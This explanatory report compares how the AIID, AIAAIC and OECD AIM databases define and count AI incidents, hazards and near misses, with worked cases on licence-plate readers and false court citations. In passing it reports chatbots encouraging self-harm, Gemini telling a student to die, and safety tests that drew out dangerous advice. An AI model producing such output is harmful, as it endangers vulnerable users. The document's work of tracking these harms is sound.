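# Reconciling AI incident records across databases with different inclusion rules

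## The databases that record AI harms

An AI incident database is a public collection of records of events in which an AI system harmed people, property or the environment, or nearly did. Three such databases cover all kinds of AI: the AI Incident Database (AIID), the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies Repository (AIAAIC), and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM). Few laws require companies to tell the public when their AI causes harm, so people who want to know what kinds of harm AI causes, and how much, mostly start with these three.

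The databases differ greatly in size. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, found 1,460 incidents in AIID in spring 2026, when AIM held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. Hazards are the OECD's word for events that could plausibly lead to harm but have not. AIM has grown quickly since. The front page of OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which adds incidents and hazards together, showed about 17,629 in mid-September 2026 and about 19,533 at the start of December.

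For at least one kind of harm, AIM seems to record fewer cases than AIID despite having more entries. Mengesha and colleagues searched both databases for cases from 2024 and 2025 in which chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm among American users, or failed to discourage it. They found 85 matching entries in AIM and 14 in AIID. After they removed repeats and articles about general patterns, they were left with four individual cases from AIM and eight from AIID. A single topic is weak evidence about whole databases, but it shows that the ratio of entries can differ from the ratio of harms.

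### Reports, records and incidents

Part of the trouble is that people use the word "incident" for an event, a report about it, and a database's record of it. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), the manual for AIID's editors, gives the example of a robotaxi blocking an ambulance. The blocking is the incident. If a local newspaper runs a story about it and a regulator publishes a notice about its investigation some weeks later, those are two reports. AIID's editors would attach both to one record, which they call an "incident ID". AIM could well end up with two records, because its software gathers articles about an event for only four days and a later article is likely to start a new record.

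A published total may count reports, incidents or database records. According to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), AIID held 5,499 processed reports on 1,366 incidents in March 2026, or about four reports per incident. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), a study of how organisations respond to AI failures, starts from 9,705 items, which it calls news articles in one place and incident entries in another. Both descriptions are fair, since the researchers took one article for each record in the three databases. But they did not remove duplicates across databases, so 9,705 is the number of records, and the number of distinct incidents is probably smaller.

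AIID's identifier numbers are not a count of incidents, because when editors find two records of one event, they retire one number and redirect it to the other. AIID's front page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, displayed Incident 1697 in September 2026, but that does not mean the database held 1,697 incidents. A high number also does not mean that the event was recent. Incident 1690, on the same page, concerns a Kansas police lieutenant who used a licence-plate reader system to monitor his estranged wife, and the local news story about it dates from October 2022. Atherton (2026), reviewing the 148 numbers that AIID added between May and July 2026, warned that some came from working through older reporting.

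### AIID

AIID was modeled on aviation, where American law requires the industry to report accidents to the Federal Aviation Administration. AI had nothing comparable. Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of technology companies, academics and civil-society groups, launched the database in November 2020. Its *When AI Systems Fail* explained that practitioners had no formal way to find out about past mistakes and learn from them. Its *Tracking When AI Systems Fail* said the database started with more than 1,000 reports.

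Most of that collection came from web searches. Sam Yoon, a research assistant, took keywords from links that two other contributors had collected, searched Google with them and opened the promising results on the first three pages. Yoon left out results that were hypothetical or academic, or that involved no real harm. The AI Incident Database's *Initial Collection Methodology* therefore says the collection should be treated as representative of "public incidents", meaning those notorious enough for the popular or research press to cover.

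The Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit that exists for this purpose, now runs AIID. Anyone can submit a report, and human editors decide whether it belongs in an existing record, needs a new one or falls outside the database's scope. Mengesha and colleagues write that AIID had received 5,866 submissions by spring 2026, of which 4,932 came from 123 named contributors and the rest from anonymous ones. Most contributors send in articles they have read that describe an incident, rather than searching for incidents.

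The work is much more concentrated than those figures suggest. The *About* page of the AI Incident Database (AIID) lists only two incident editors, Daniel Atherton and Sean McGregor, and its leaderboard credits Atherton with 3,336 reports and 902 new incidents. Those counts are equal to more than half of the spring 2026 total for reports and about three-fifths of the total for incidents. AIID's contents therefore depend a good deal on what one person reads. Atherton acknowledges this effect, attributing a dense cluster of reporting from Kosovo in the May to July 2026 batch to the editorial process.

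Researchers can download the complete AI Incident Database (AIID) through a link on its *Apps and Summaries* page, which also has charts of how incidents accumulate and how long after each event the first report appeared. Atherton and McGregor advise checking anything important against the live site, because editors may have merged or changed records since the download.

### AIAAIC

AIAAIC is a little older and has a wider scope. Charlie Pownall founded it in 2019, according to the data journalist Jeremy Singer-Vine on the blog beSpacific. The repository covers algorithms and automation as well as AI, and controversies as well as incidents. It also has entries for systems, such as the language model GPT-4, and for datasets, such as the face collection Labeled Faces in the Wild, so its total number of entries is not a count of events.

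The project describes itself as an independent, open, public-interest initiative. Its staff and volunteers work from public sources and submissions from the public, and they review each submission against criteria in a user guide. In its submission form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, AIAAIC especially asks for cases with demonstrable harm and cases where secrecy about a system contributed to a backlash. Its interest in the second kind helps explain why the repository can include public controversies in which no one can identify an injury.

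The size of AIAAIC is harder to determine. Turri and Dzombak (2022), in *Why We Need to Know More*, reported that it had over 850 examples. They could find only three public databases of AI incidents at the time, and the third, *Where in the World is AI?*, was a map with more than 400 examples of both harmful and helpful systems. In 2026, *When AI Fails, What's Next?* used 1,478 entries from AIAAIC and 1,200 from AIID.

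AIAAIC keeps its data in a Google spreadsheet that anyone may copy and reuse under the project's terms. But in a 2024 version of the sheet, only premium members have access to the data on impacts, which a person comparing harms across databases would most want.

### AIM

The OECD built AIM for governments. In a post announcing the beta version in late 2023, the OECD said the monitor was meant to supply real-time evidence for policy and regulatory decisions and to inform a common framework for reporting incidents across countries. An OECD expert group develops the monitor with support from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, a philanthropy.

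Software selects the entries for the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM). The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the steps in use since November 2024. AIM draws on Event Registry, a news platform that processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into "events". It takes the events with AI-related tags, about 1,000 a day. A small language model discards those that look irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then label each article separately. If two out of three articles are labelled as hazards, the whole event becomes a hazard, whatever its first label was. Another model writes the title, the summary and details such as harm type and country. Finally, the software finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and a model checks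 whether any of them belong with the new entry.

AIM can be so large because its published method does not have a person approve each entry. The methodology page gives the yield as around 10 incidents or hazards a day in one place and an average of 30 in another, but the counter on the front page rose by about 24 a day between mid-September and the start of December 2026. AIID added 148 new incident numbers in three months, or fewer than two a day.

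The OECD used older machine-learning methods for entries from before November 2024 and is relabelling those entries with the new process. Until it finishes, a time series that spans that date mixes two procedures. AIM also offers no bulk download, so Mengesha and colleagues had to export results in batches of up to 100, varying the dates, and then combine them.

### Trackers that reuse AIID, and trackers with a narrower subject

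The MIT AI Incident Tracker is often listed with these three, but it collects no incidents of its own. It reclassifies AIID's records using the cause and risk categories of the MIT AI Risk Repository, the risk levels in the EU's AI Act, and severity scores for ten types of harm. Those labels are useful, but any gap or burst of editorial effort in AIID also shows up in the tracker.

Our World in Data's widely used yearly chart, *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025), also takes its figures from AIID, by way of the AI Index, an annual report from Stanford University. Because the MIT tracker and this chart both draw on AIID, a rise in incidents that appears in all three counts as only one piece of evidence.

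Other trackers cover a single subject. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues failures of AI agents, systems that act through software tools and delegated authority. It contains 487 records, drawn from 602 candidates after 115 duplicates were merged. Only 184 of the records involved harm to a real party; most of the others are security flaws or researchers' demonstrations. Google's Threat Intelligence Group publishes an AI Threat Tracker on how attackers use AI tools. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration requires companies to report certain crashes that involve automated driving or advanced driver assistance, so its file is one of the few here based on a legal duty. Slides on the website of NIST, the American standards agency, list about seven bodies that deal with AI or algorithmic incidents, about six that track data breaches and about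 nine concerned with online and child safety.

| Database | Operator | Source material | Who or what selects | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | Responsible AI Collaborative | Submitted reports, mostly news articles | Human editors | 1,460 incidents (spring 2026) |
| AIAAIC | Independent project founded by Charlie Pownall | Public sources and submissions | Human curators | 1,478 entries used in a 2026 study |
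| AIM | OECD | News from Event Registry | Language models | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards (spring 2026); about 19,533 together (December 2026) |
| MIT AI Incident Tracker | MIT | AIID's records | No selection of its own | 1,366 incidents (March 2026) |
| Agent Incident Registry | Kumar and colleagues | Advisories, disclosures, press, other databases | Human curator | 487 records (September 2026) |

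### What people ask of the data

Policymakers and risk managers mostly want to know which AI harms are getting worse. Between January and April 2026, Mengesha and colleagues consulted 42 professionals in government, industry, civil society and research, who asked for clarity about which harms are becoming more frequent or severe and which matter for their own work. Journalists ask similar questions. TIME used incident data to examine which AI harms are growing and which companies appear most often. An OECD paper examines how media attention moves among 14 themes, such as child safety, privacy and cyberattacks, which is a more modest question and easier to answer with AIM.

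Researchers tend to use the records to study something other than the incidents themselves. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) examined in *Whose Risks Count?* whether companies warn their investors about the kinds of harm their AI later causes. They matched 1,901 incidents to company filings with the American securities regulator. In half of the cases, the company did not disclose that type of risk before the incident or in its next filing. Kumar and colleagues used their registry to check a security test for AI agents. All 1,054 cases in the test began with an attacker, but 92 of the registry's records were failures with no attacker.

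Before matching any records, Allmendinger and colleagues screened AIM's entries for actual harm, grouped repeated records and merged the overlaps among the three databases. This left 9,001 incidents since 2016, of which 6,129 came from AIM. AIM's own counter showed more than 17,000 at the time. Excluding hazards explains part of the difference, but the screening and merging also involved judgements that another team might have made differently.

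Two databases can differ in which events they admit, how they count and classify them, and which events never reach them. On 1 December 2026, AIM listed as a hazard Nvidia and SpaceX's plan to put an AI data centre into orbit, whereas AIID's guide for editors excludes forecasts and speculative scenarios with no event behind them. The robotaxi that blocked the ambulance can be counted as one record or two. AIM's software classifies a faked photograph of an ailing Egyptian actress as "reputational" harm, which is not one of the MIT repository's 24 risk types, so a researcher using those types has to classify it differently. A credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where no journalist investigates it will probably appear in none of the databases.

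## What counts as harm: incidents, near misses and hazards

AIID and AIAAIC can both classify an event as an incident even if nobody came to harm. Under the OECD's definitions, which AIM follows, such an event is at most a hazard. If a self-driving car misses a cyclist only because the cyclist swerves, AIID's editors can record an incident, while the OECD would call it a hazard. Kumar and colleagues accurately say that AIID contains incidents, AIM contains incidents or hazards, and AIAAIC contains incidents or controversies, but "incident" does not mean the same thing in all three databases.

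Each definition also combines three criteria: whether harm must have occurred, which kinds of harm qualify, and how severe the harm must be. Two databases can match on one criterion and differ on the others.

### The definitions

AIID's editors count any "alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment" as an incident if an AI system is implicated. They class alleged harms and near harms that have "yet to occur or be detected" separately, as issues. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) introduced issues because reports that described a risk but no event had been piling up in AIID's review queue. One was a news story about an AI "prosecutor" in China that could supposedly press charges with 97% accuracy. The editors thought harm was inevitable, but they could not record the story as an incident because no harm had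 happened yet.

The definitions have changed slightly since 2022. At that time, the short definition of an incident did not mention people, property or the environment, and an issue covered harms but not near harms. In Version 2 of the editors' guide, dated 1 October 2026, Atherton and McGregor kept the distinction between incidents and issues. Most of what they added concerns how editors apply it. On harm, the main additions are guidance on influence operations and new tags for harmed interests, including privacy, environmental quality and "epistemic integrity", meaning the ability of a particular audience or institution to know and verify things.

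*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) quotes AIAAIC's definition of an incident as a "sudden known or unknown event" that has become public, amounts to "a disruption, loss, emergency, or crisis", and "causes or potentially causes harm". The harm clause may be a recent addition, since *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) quotes a version that ends before it. AIAAIC also accepts controversies, so an entry does not have to meet this definition.

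The OECD's definitions are the most elaborate. A preparatory paper by the OECD (2023) surveyed how other fields define incidents, and Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, built on that survey of more than 30 frameworks, standards and laws. They define an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four harms:

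- (a) "injury or harm to the health" of one or more people, including psychological harm;
- (b) "disruption of the management and operation of critical infrastructure", which in some countries includes the financial and electoral systems;
- (c) "violations of human rights or a breach of obligations under the applicable law", where that law protects fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights;
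- (d) "harm to property, communities or the environment".

A hazard is an event, circumstance or series of events that could plausibly lead to any of these harms. Perset and Aranda also define two more severe tiers of incident and one of hazard. A serious incident involves a death, serious harm to health, property, communities or the environment, a serious violation of rights, or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. An AI disaster is a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may overwhelm its ability to cope. A serious hazard could plausibly lead to a serious incident or a disaster.

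### Whether harm has to have happened

AIID does not require that harm occurred, but it must have come close. Under Atherton and McGregor's test for near harm, the AI system must have helped create a chain of events that could readily have caused harm, and something outside the system must have stopped it. If a robot moves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power, that is a near harm. If the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, it usually isn't, because the safeguard was part of the system. If a bank employee stops a customer from sending money to a voice-cloning scammer, the attempted fraud is a near harm, which AIID's editors count as an incident.

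Perset and Aranda put near misses under hazards, together with AI-related risks that could lead to an incident. The OECD's hazard category therefore covers both near misses, which AIID's editors count as incidents, and risks with no event behind them, which they count as issues. It probably also includes the robot that shut itself down. Under AIAAIC's definition, events that caused harm and events that only could have are both incidents.

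The definitions also differ in how likely the harm has to be. AIID's editors ask whether harm could "readily" have followed, the OECD asks whether it could "plausibly" follow, and AIAAIC asks only whether the event "potentially" causes it. None of them gives a probability for its term, so editors have to judge each case.

### Which kinds of harm qualify

AIID's short definition mentions only people, property and the environment, but Atherton and McGregor read it broadly to include psychological harm, financial loss, reputational injury, interference with civil liberties, and institutional or political harm. AIAAIC's definition lists no kinds of harm. According to the OECD's *AIAAIC Repository* page, the project began as a private effort to understand the reputational risks of AI, so reputational damage has presumably been in scope from the start.

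Much of this harm is intangible. *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, a framework from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), defines intangible harm as harm that nobody can directly observe or that has no material or physical effect. Tangible harm is easier to detect, and data about it are more consistent, so editors of different databases probably agree more often about car crashes than about damaged reputations.

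The OECD also counts intangible harms, though the clause they fall under is not always obvious. Perset and Aranda put reputational harm to a person under (c), as a matter of fundamental rights, but to a company under (d), as harm to property. Hate speech, misinformation and disinformation fall under (c). Harm to an election falls under (b) in countries that treat elections as critical infrastructure, and in other countries under (d), as harm to communities.

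AIID's editors are stricter about damage to public information. Atherton and McGregor tell them to look for a bounded campaign or deployment with a documented adverse consequence. A misleading AI-generated meme about a politician does not qualify just because it is misleading, and a diffuse worry about fake content is at most an issue. The OECD does not require a bounded campaign. It ties disinformation to a breach of fundamental rights, but it's unclear how much that excludes.

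Training data is another point of disagreement. Perset and Aranda note that training a model on proprietary information could infringe copyright, so an AI system can cause harm before anyone has used it. Atherton and McGregor tell editors not to record an event merely because someone collected data to train AI. AIAAIC has entries on OpenAI scraping YouTube to train GPT-4 and on Adobe training its Firefly model on competitors' images. Agarwal and Nene concluded that whether these two are incidents depends on the definition. The earlier OECD definition they used did not mention intellectual property, but the 2024 definition does, so there is now a stronger case for counting both as incidents.

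### How severe the harm must be

None of the databases requires severe harm. Atherton and McGregor accept an unjustified account suspension, a court filing that was later corrected, or brief damage to a person's reputation. They exclude ordinary inconveniences, such as an annoyed user, a product that fails to answer, or a service that goes offline. An outage that draws thousands of complaints is still not an incident unless it does something like interrupt emergency care.

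The OECD sets no explicit minimum for an ordinary incident. It separates the tiers by severity, and Perset and Aranda let each jurisdiction decide what is serious. They also allow that small incidents can add up to a serious one.

AIAAIC's editors do not seem to treat "disruption, loss, emergency, or crisis" as a higher bar, although it sounds like one. One AIAAIC entry that Agarwal and Nene examined is about ChatGPT producing gibberish. Under AIID's guide, that would be degraded performance, which editors leave out unless it had meaningful consequences for someone.

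### Five hard cases

Two of the cases in the table are real events from November 2024 that Allmendinger and colleagues use as examples. In one, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. In the other, Google altered its search algorithms, and independent media outlets in Turkey lost 60–80% of their traffic. Both are in the researchers' merged data, so at least one of the three databases had a record of each. Verdicts marked "inferred" come from reading the written rules, and the rest come from what AIID's editors did.

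| Case | AIID | AIAAIC | OECD definitions (AIM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot tells a student to die | Incident if it caused psychological injury or nearly led to harm; otherwise probably an issue (inferred) | Incident (inferred) | Incident if it harmed the student's mental health; otherwise hazard (inferred) |
| A safety test draws out dangerous advice | Issue or out of scope under the current guide (inferred); editors have recorded such tests as incidents | Possibly an incident, more likely a controversy (inferred) | Hazard (inferred) |
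| A self-driving car brakes just in time | Not an incident if the car handled the situation as designed; incident if it drove unsafely or something outside it prevented a crash (inferred) | Incident if it becomes public (inferred) | Hazard if a crash was plausible (inferred) |
| A search change cuts traffic to independent media | Incident (inferred) | Incident or controversy (inferred) | Incident (inferred) |
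| Researchers publish a vulnerability that nobody has exploited | Issue | Unclear (inferred) | Hazard (inferred) |

The classification of the chatbot case depends on how the student reacted. Atherton and McGregor tell editors not to treat a response as an incident merely because it is false or offensive, but to look for something further, such as psychological injury or a credible chain of events leading towards harm. If the student had laughed off the message, the classification under AIID's and the OECD's rules would probably change. AIAAIC's would not, since the message could still have hurt someone.

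AIID's current guide, Version 2, by Atherton and McGregor, presumes that failures confined to testing are not incidents. But in the search on chatbots and self-harm by Mengesha and colleagues, three of the 12 AIID matches from 2025 were safety tests. Those records predate Version 2, and the presumption allows exceptions, so the editors may not have broken any rule. Still, readers cannot rely on the guide alone to know what the database contains.

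Some tests reveal harm already happening outside the test. Allmendinger and colleagues' data include a study in which Stanford researchers ran recordings of interviews through speech recognition tools from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. The average word error rate was 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers. These products were already on the market, so Black customers were probably getting worse service. The study is therefore a stronger case for recording an incident than a test in which someone persuades a chatbot to give advice that no user ever received.

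The braking car shows a weakness in AIID's near-harm test. If the car's own software stops it in time, there is usually no near harm because the safeguard worked, but there is near harm if a pedestrian jumps clear. The test is less clear when a safety driver hits the brake. Atherton and McGregor say that an AI system may include its human operators, so one editor could treat the driver as an outside intervention and another as part of the system. They avoid the problem in some cases by treating an unsafe manoeuvre as an incident in its own right.

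The Turkish outlets had lost visitors. Allmendinger and colleagues describe this as a threat to the outlets' revenue and press freedom, which leaves open whether either had been harmed. If lost traffic counts as harm to a publisher's business, the event is an incident under the OECD's clause (d). If only lost income counts, the event might be a hazard unless income is known to have fallen. AIID's editors would probably accept it without settling this question, because their guide treats a consequential ranking of an identifiable group as an incident.

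McGregor and colleagues decided that a report that slight changes to street signs could fool machine learning systems was not an incident, because nobody had exploited the vulnerability. An attack that used it could count as an incident, as could a failed attack that came close to harming a real target. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* similarly distinguishes vulnerability repositories, which hold potential weaknesses, from incident databases, which hold actual events. AIM covers both because it includes hazards. AIAAIC's rule is hard to apply to a published flaw, which is potentially harmful but not obviously a sudden disruption or crisis.

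### Whether to count near misses

The main argument for counting near misses comes from aviation. The AI Incident Database (AIID)'s *Defining an "AI Incident"* explains that an aviation accident involves substantial damage or loss of life, while an incident is an event that substantially raises the risk of an accident. A small cockpit fire is an incident if the crew quickly puts it out, but an accident if it burns them first. Both fires may have the same cause, and investigators who study the harmless one can fix that cause before anyone is hurt. Deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970, which AIID credits partly to this kind of continual self-examination. It is hard to tell how much of the fall came from near-miss data.

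Sidhu and colleagues point out that mature high-risk industries routinely collect data on near misses, and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent. Without one, people may not learn about dangerous conditions until someone is hurt. The OECD says in its overview page, *AI Incidents*, that it wants to use near-incidents as well as incidents to document what risky systems have in common.

The argument against counting near misses is that they have no natural limit. A widely used chatbot gives many wrong answers every day, and someone could have acted on almost any of them. Editors count the ones they can imagine ending badly, so the count can rise when editors become more worried about AI, even if AI behaves no differently. This matters a good deal for AIM, where hazards made up 37% of all entries in spring 2026. Some of those hazards, like the plan for a data centre in orbit, are not near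 misses in any ordinary sense.

AIID's test is a reasonable answer to this, because it requires a real event and something that intervened. But it loses useful information, because it usually leaves out AI failures that a built-in safeguard caught. If an automatic extinguisher put out the cockpit fire, the risk of an accident would still have gone up, and engineers would still want to know why the fire started.

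There seems to be a strong case for collecting near misses, because they are useful for learning about causes. But a separate label would serve that purpose just as well as adding them to a total of harms, so the case for adding them is weak. AIID has no such label among its basic record types, and AIM's hazard label is too broad to identify near misses.

### Why AIM's incidents are not AIID's incidents

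Setting AIM to show only incidents removes the near misses that AIID's editors keep. Restoring them means including all hazards, because AIM has no separate label for near misses. This also brings in forecasts, business plans and unexploited vulnerabilities, which AIID's editors would class as issues or reject.

Removing hazards from AIM still leaves entries that AIID's rule excludes. Mengesha and colleagues found that AIM's filters let through articles about general patterns and accounts of potential vulnerabilities. They restricted their AIM search on chatbots and self-harm to entries involving death, physical injury or psychological harm, but most of the matches were still repeats or composite stories about a series of cases.

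The label can also depend on how journalists wrote about the event. The OECD gives each event the label that fits most of its articles, so the software could label a real injury as a hazard if most of the coverage discusses what might happen next. An "incidents only" search would then miss the injury.

A perfect filter based on AIID's written rule also would not reproduce what AIID contains. Of its 14 matches in the self-harm search, three were the safety tests and another three were composite stories, including one based on an OpenAI statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thinking. Mengesha and colleagues' software estimated between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm in AIID's 2025 matches, nearly all of them from two of the composite stories.

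Allmendinger and colleagues screened AIM's entries again for actual harm rather than relying on its labels, but they describe no such screen for records from AIID and AIAAIC. Their 9,001 incidents therefore seem to combine AIM events that passed this screen with records from two databases that also accept near misses or potential harm.

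## When AI counts as involved, and on what evidence

An inclusion rule also has to define how AI must be connected to the harm. The connection is usually obvious when a self-driving car hits someone, but less so when a person causes the harm with only some help from AI, as in a scam or a stalking case. Sometimes nobody knows whether the person used AI.

### How AI must be connected to the harm

AIID's editors ask whether an AI system is "implicated" in an event. Atherton and McGregor explain that the system must have played an important role in the chain of events, but need not have been the only or main cause. An event does not qualify if the editors judge that the same harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. Misuse can qualify even when the tool worked as its makers intended.

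The OECD's clause is looser. It requires the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system to lead to the harm "directly or indirectly", but doesn't limit the number of steps in between.

CSET's stricter harm framework requires a harm that "can be directly linked to a consequence of the behavior of" an AI system, according to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts*. AIAAIC also covers algorithms and automation, so its curators can record harm from quite simple software that isn't AI.

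These differences affect which events are recorded as AI incidents. Suppose a company's AI programme exposes employees' data because of an ordinary fault in its access controls. Atherton and McGregor put this outside AIID's scope because no AI component caused the leak. Under the OECD's wording, it could be an incident because the company's development of AI led indirectly to a breach of privacy.

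Suppose a benefits office stops people's payments because someone typed the wrong income limit into a program. AIAAIC could record that as a failure of automation. The OECD would probably leave it out, because it defines an AI system as one that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", and a program that compares a number with a fixed limit doesn't infer much. AIID's editors would probably leave it out too, although their definition of AI mentions classification, which gives them a little more room to include it.

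A harder example is Incident 1691, which was on the front page of the AI Incident Database (AIID) in September 2026. A student stabbed three five-year-old boys in Zürich in October 2024, and according to the indictment he used ChatGPT in his planning and bought beef to practise on. The OECD's terms "use" and "indirectly" would cover the attack if the chatbot's help contributed to it. CSET's requirement of a direct link would probably exclude it, because the student inflicted the injuries himself. It is doubtful whether the case passes AIID's own test, since the student was so determined that he might have carried out much the same attack without a chatbot.

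Events that meet CSET's causal test will usually also meet the others. A possible exception is a harm that would have happened anyway. If screening software rejects a tenant whom the landlord would have rejected without it, the rejection is directly linked to the software's behaviour, but a strict reading of AIID's test would exclude it.

CSET's analysts applied their definition to a portion of AIID's records, with two people classifying each incident independently. In the sector chart, the annotated incidents have 268 labels, of which 174, or about 65%, belong to incidents that meet CSET's definition. Incidents can fail to meet it for reasons other than a weak causal link, so the causal clause accounts for only some of the difference. The share also varies by sector, with 14 of 16 labels remaining for law enforcement but only six of 15 for education.

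### How sure the editors must be

AIID records public allegations, and its editors do not decide whether each one is true. Atherton and McGregor ask for at least one source that clearly supports the date, the system, the mechanism and the harm. The source need not name the exact model, but it must establish that AI was involved. A deepfake detector's output alone may not be enough. Editors mark remaining doubt with "allegedly" or "reportedly", as for a claim in a pending lawsuit, and state directly what a court has found or a company has admitted.

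Incident titles use words such as "reportedly" too inconsistently for researchers to rely on them to separate strong cases from weak ones. The title of Incident 1697 includes "reportedly" in describing a former California police officer's use of a licence-plate reader system to track people, although he has pleaded guilty to illegally accessing police databases for that purpose. The title of Incident 1690 presents a Kansas lieutenant's use of such a system to monitor his wife as fact, but the story shown beneath it is about his arrest. That record may contain later reports that justify the wording, but a program that searched titles for "reportedly" would still treat the case with the guilty plea as the weaker one.

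AIM has no separate standard of proof, and the OECD says it does not independently verify the accuracy of the news stories AIM uses. The MIT Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* adds an assessment of information quality and confidence to AIID's records. This assessment is useful, but an incident can be classified with high confidence even when the evidence that AI was involved is weak.

*AI Hacking Incidents*, a website that tracks cyberattacks in which attackers used AI, grades each case on exactly that question:

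- **Confirmed:** the model provider, the victim, a government or the primary investigator states that the attackers used AI, and has evidence such as the provider's logs, recovered prompts, a recording or malware that calls a language model.
- **Strong:** a credible security firm or agency infers AI use from traces, such as code that a language model seems to have written.
- **Suspected:** AI use is plausible, but the evidence is thin, second-hand, from a single secondary source or from the attacker's own claims.

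The grades don't depend on how bad the attack was. For 2024, the site lists attempts to imitate the voices of the chief executives of LastPass, Wiz and Ferrari. It grades the LastPass case as confirmed, the Wiz case as strong and the Ferrari case as suspected.

By 17 November 2026 the site listed 289 attacks.

| Period | All grades | Confirmed | Strong | Suspected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
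| 2024 | 27 | 14 | 9 | 4 |
| 2025 to 17 November 2026 | 257 | 131 | 99 | 27 |
| Total | 289 | 146 | 110 | 33 |

Of the 257 attacks in the last period, 80 are from 2025 and 177 are from 2026. Keeping only the confirmed cases cuts the total roughly in half. But it hardly changes the growth after 2024, because confirmed cases made up 52% of the total that year and 51% since then.

A case can be labeled "confirmed" without two independent sources that agree. Of the 289 attacks, only 57 have two or more independent publishers and 201 have one. The site's only source for the remaining 31 is an incident database. So at least 89 of the 146 confirmed cases have fewer than two independent publishers.

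The grade also depends on who could see the AI being used. An attacker who uses ChatGPT leaves logs with OpenAI, while one who runs an open-weight model on a private computer leaves none with the model's developer. Five of the 14 confirmed cases from 2024 are February entries about hacking groups that used ChatGPT. A count of confirmed cases therefore probably overrepresents commercial chatbots whose makers look for misuse and publish what they find.

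### A police officer with a licence-plate reader

In Incident 1697, nobody disputes that the technology worked. The Costa Mesa officer pleaded guilty to contacting a woman thousands of times and to illegally using police databases to track her romantic partners and his wife, among others. New Santa Ana (2026), a local news site, reports that the police department put him on leave in December 2023. In June 2024 he was still able to search the department's Flock licence-plate reader system for the address of the woman's new boyfriend. He later drove past the woman's home, violating a restraining order.

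Reading number plates from camera images is a form of machine perception, which AIID's guide counts as AI. Whether the system was implicated depends on the part of the harm in question. The officer probably could not have tracked the boyfriend in the same way without the system, but he could have sent the messages and driven past the house without any AI. AIID's title mentions only the tracking, the part that passes the test.

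The OECD's wording would also cover the tracking, as a use of AI that led to a violation of privacy. CSET's wording is harder to satisfy because the system behaved correctly and the harm came from what a person did with the result.

One objection is that this kind of police misconduct predates AI. Police1, a news site for police officers, quotes the district attorney, Todd Spitzer, on the fear of being tracked "through law enforcement databases", which officers could abuse before they contained any AI. If the officer had used a conventional vehicle register, AIID's editors would presumably not have recorded the case. As companies build AI into more ordinary tools, more long-standing kinds of misconduct will qualify as AI incidents, and the count will rise even if people behave no worse.

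That is a problem for anyone counting incidents, but it seems a poor reason to leave this one out. Automated plate readers make it easy to follow someone's car, which would otherwise take a good deal of police work. Marking the case clearly as misuse would help. Atherton and McGregor distinguish misuse, failure and security problems, but as aids to analysis rather than as separate types of record.

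### A court filing with false citations

In the second case, the harm is clear, but whether AI was involved is not. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026), a newsletter item, describes *State v. Smith*, a criminal appeal that the Nebraska Supreme Court decided on 4 December 2026. The court found that a lawyer's brief cited two cases that do not exist. The lawyer admitted not checking enough and could not explain the citations, but said that "no generative artificial intelligence was used to write" that section. According to the newsletter, the court removed the citations and the related arguments and referred the matter to its disciplinary counsel. The court did not determine where the citations had come from.

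A company called Axis Intelligence nevertheless listed the case among 48 incidents in its LLM Production Incident Tracker. The entry reported the lawyer's denial accurately but named generative AI as the system involved. Axis's published method excludes judgments that identify false citations without establishing their origin. If the newsletter describes the judgment correctly, the entry broke that rule.

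The newsletter could not establish how this happened. Axis screens documents with a text-matching rule and an AI model that must produce an exact quotation. Its editors can also add records themselves. Requiring an exact quotation is a weak safeguard because a sentence denying the use of generative AI contains the same key words as a sentence admitting it.

AI could still be the most likely explanation. The denial quoted in the newsletter covers only the writing of the section, and false citations can also come from using an AI tool for research. But Axis's rule requires a judgment that establishes where the citations came from, not just a likely explanation.

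Courts do not always need to determine whether AI was involved. In March 2026 the Nebraska Supreme Court decided *Prososki v. Regan*, a divorce appeal in which the opposing side asserted that numerous false citations and quotations came from generative AI. The court struck the brief, dismissed the appeal and referred the lawyer for discipline. Legal AI Governance's case summary quotes the opinion as holding that a lawyer's duties are the same "whether using AI or not". The judges could therefore punish the lawyer without finding out whether AI had written anything, but an AI incident database needs that information.

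News coverage can hide this uncertainty. Nebraska Public Media's *Nebraska Supreme Court blasts AI-authored court filings, recommends discipline* (2026) quotes the court's phrase "potentially AI-generated", but its headline omits "potentially". AIM's software could easily treat such a story as an established case of AI harm.

AIID's editors could probably record *Prososki* if they attributed the claim about AI to the opposing side. Their guide calls for a source that establishes AI involvement, but it also includes a template for notes that attribute the claim of involvement to a source. *Smith* is a weaker candidate because the newsletter mentions no one who accused the lawyer of using AI. *Prososki* would be "suspected" at best by the standards of *AI Hacking Incidents*.

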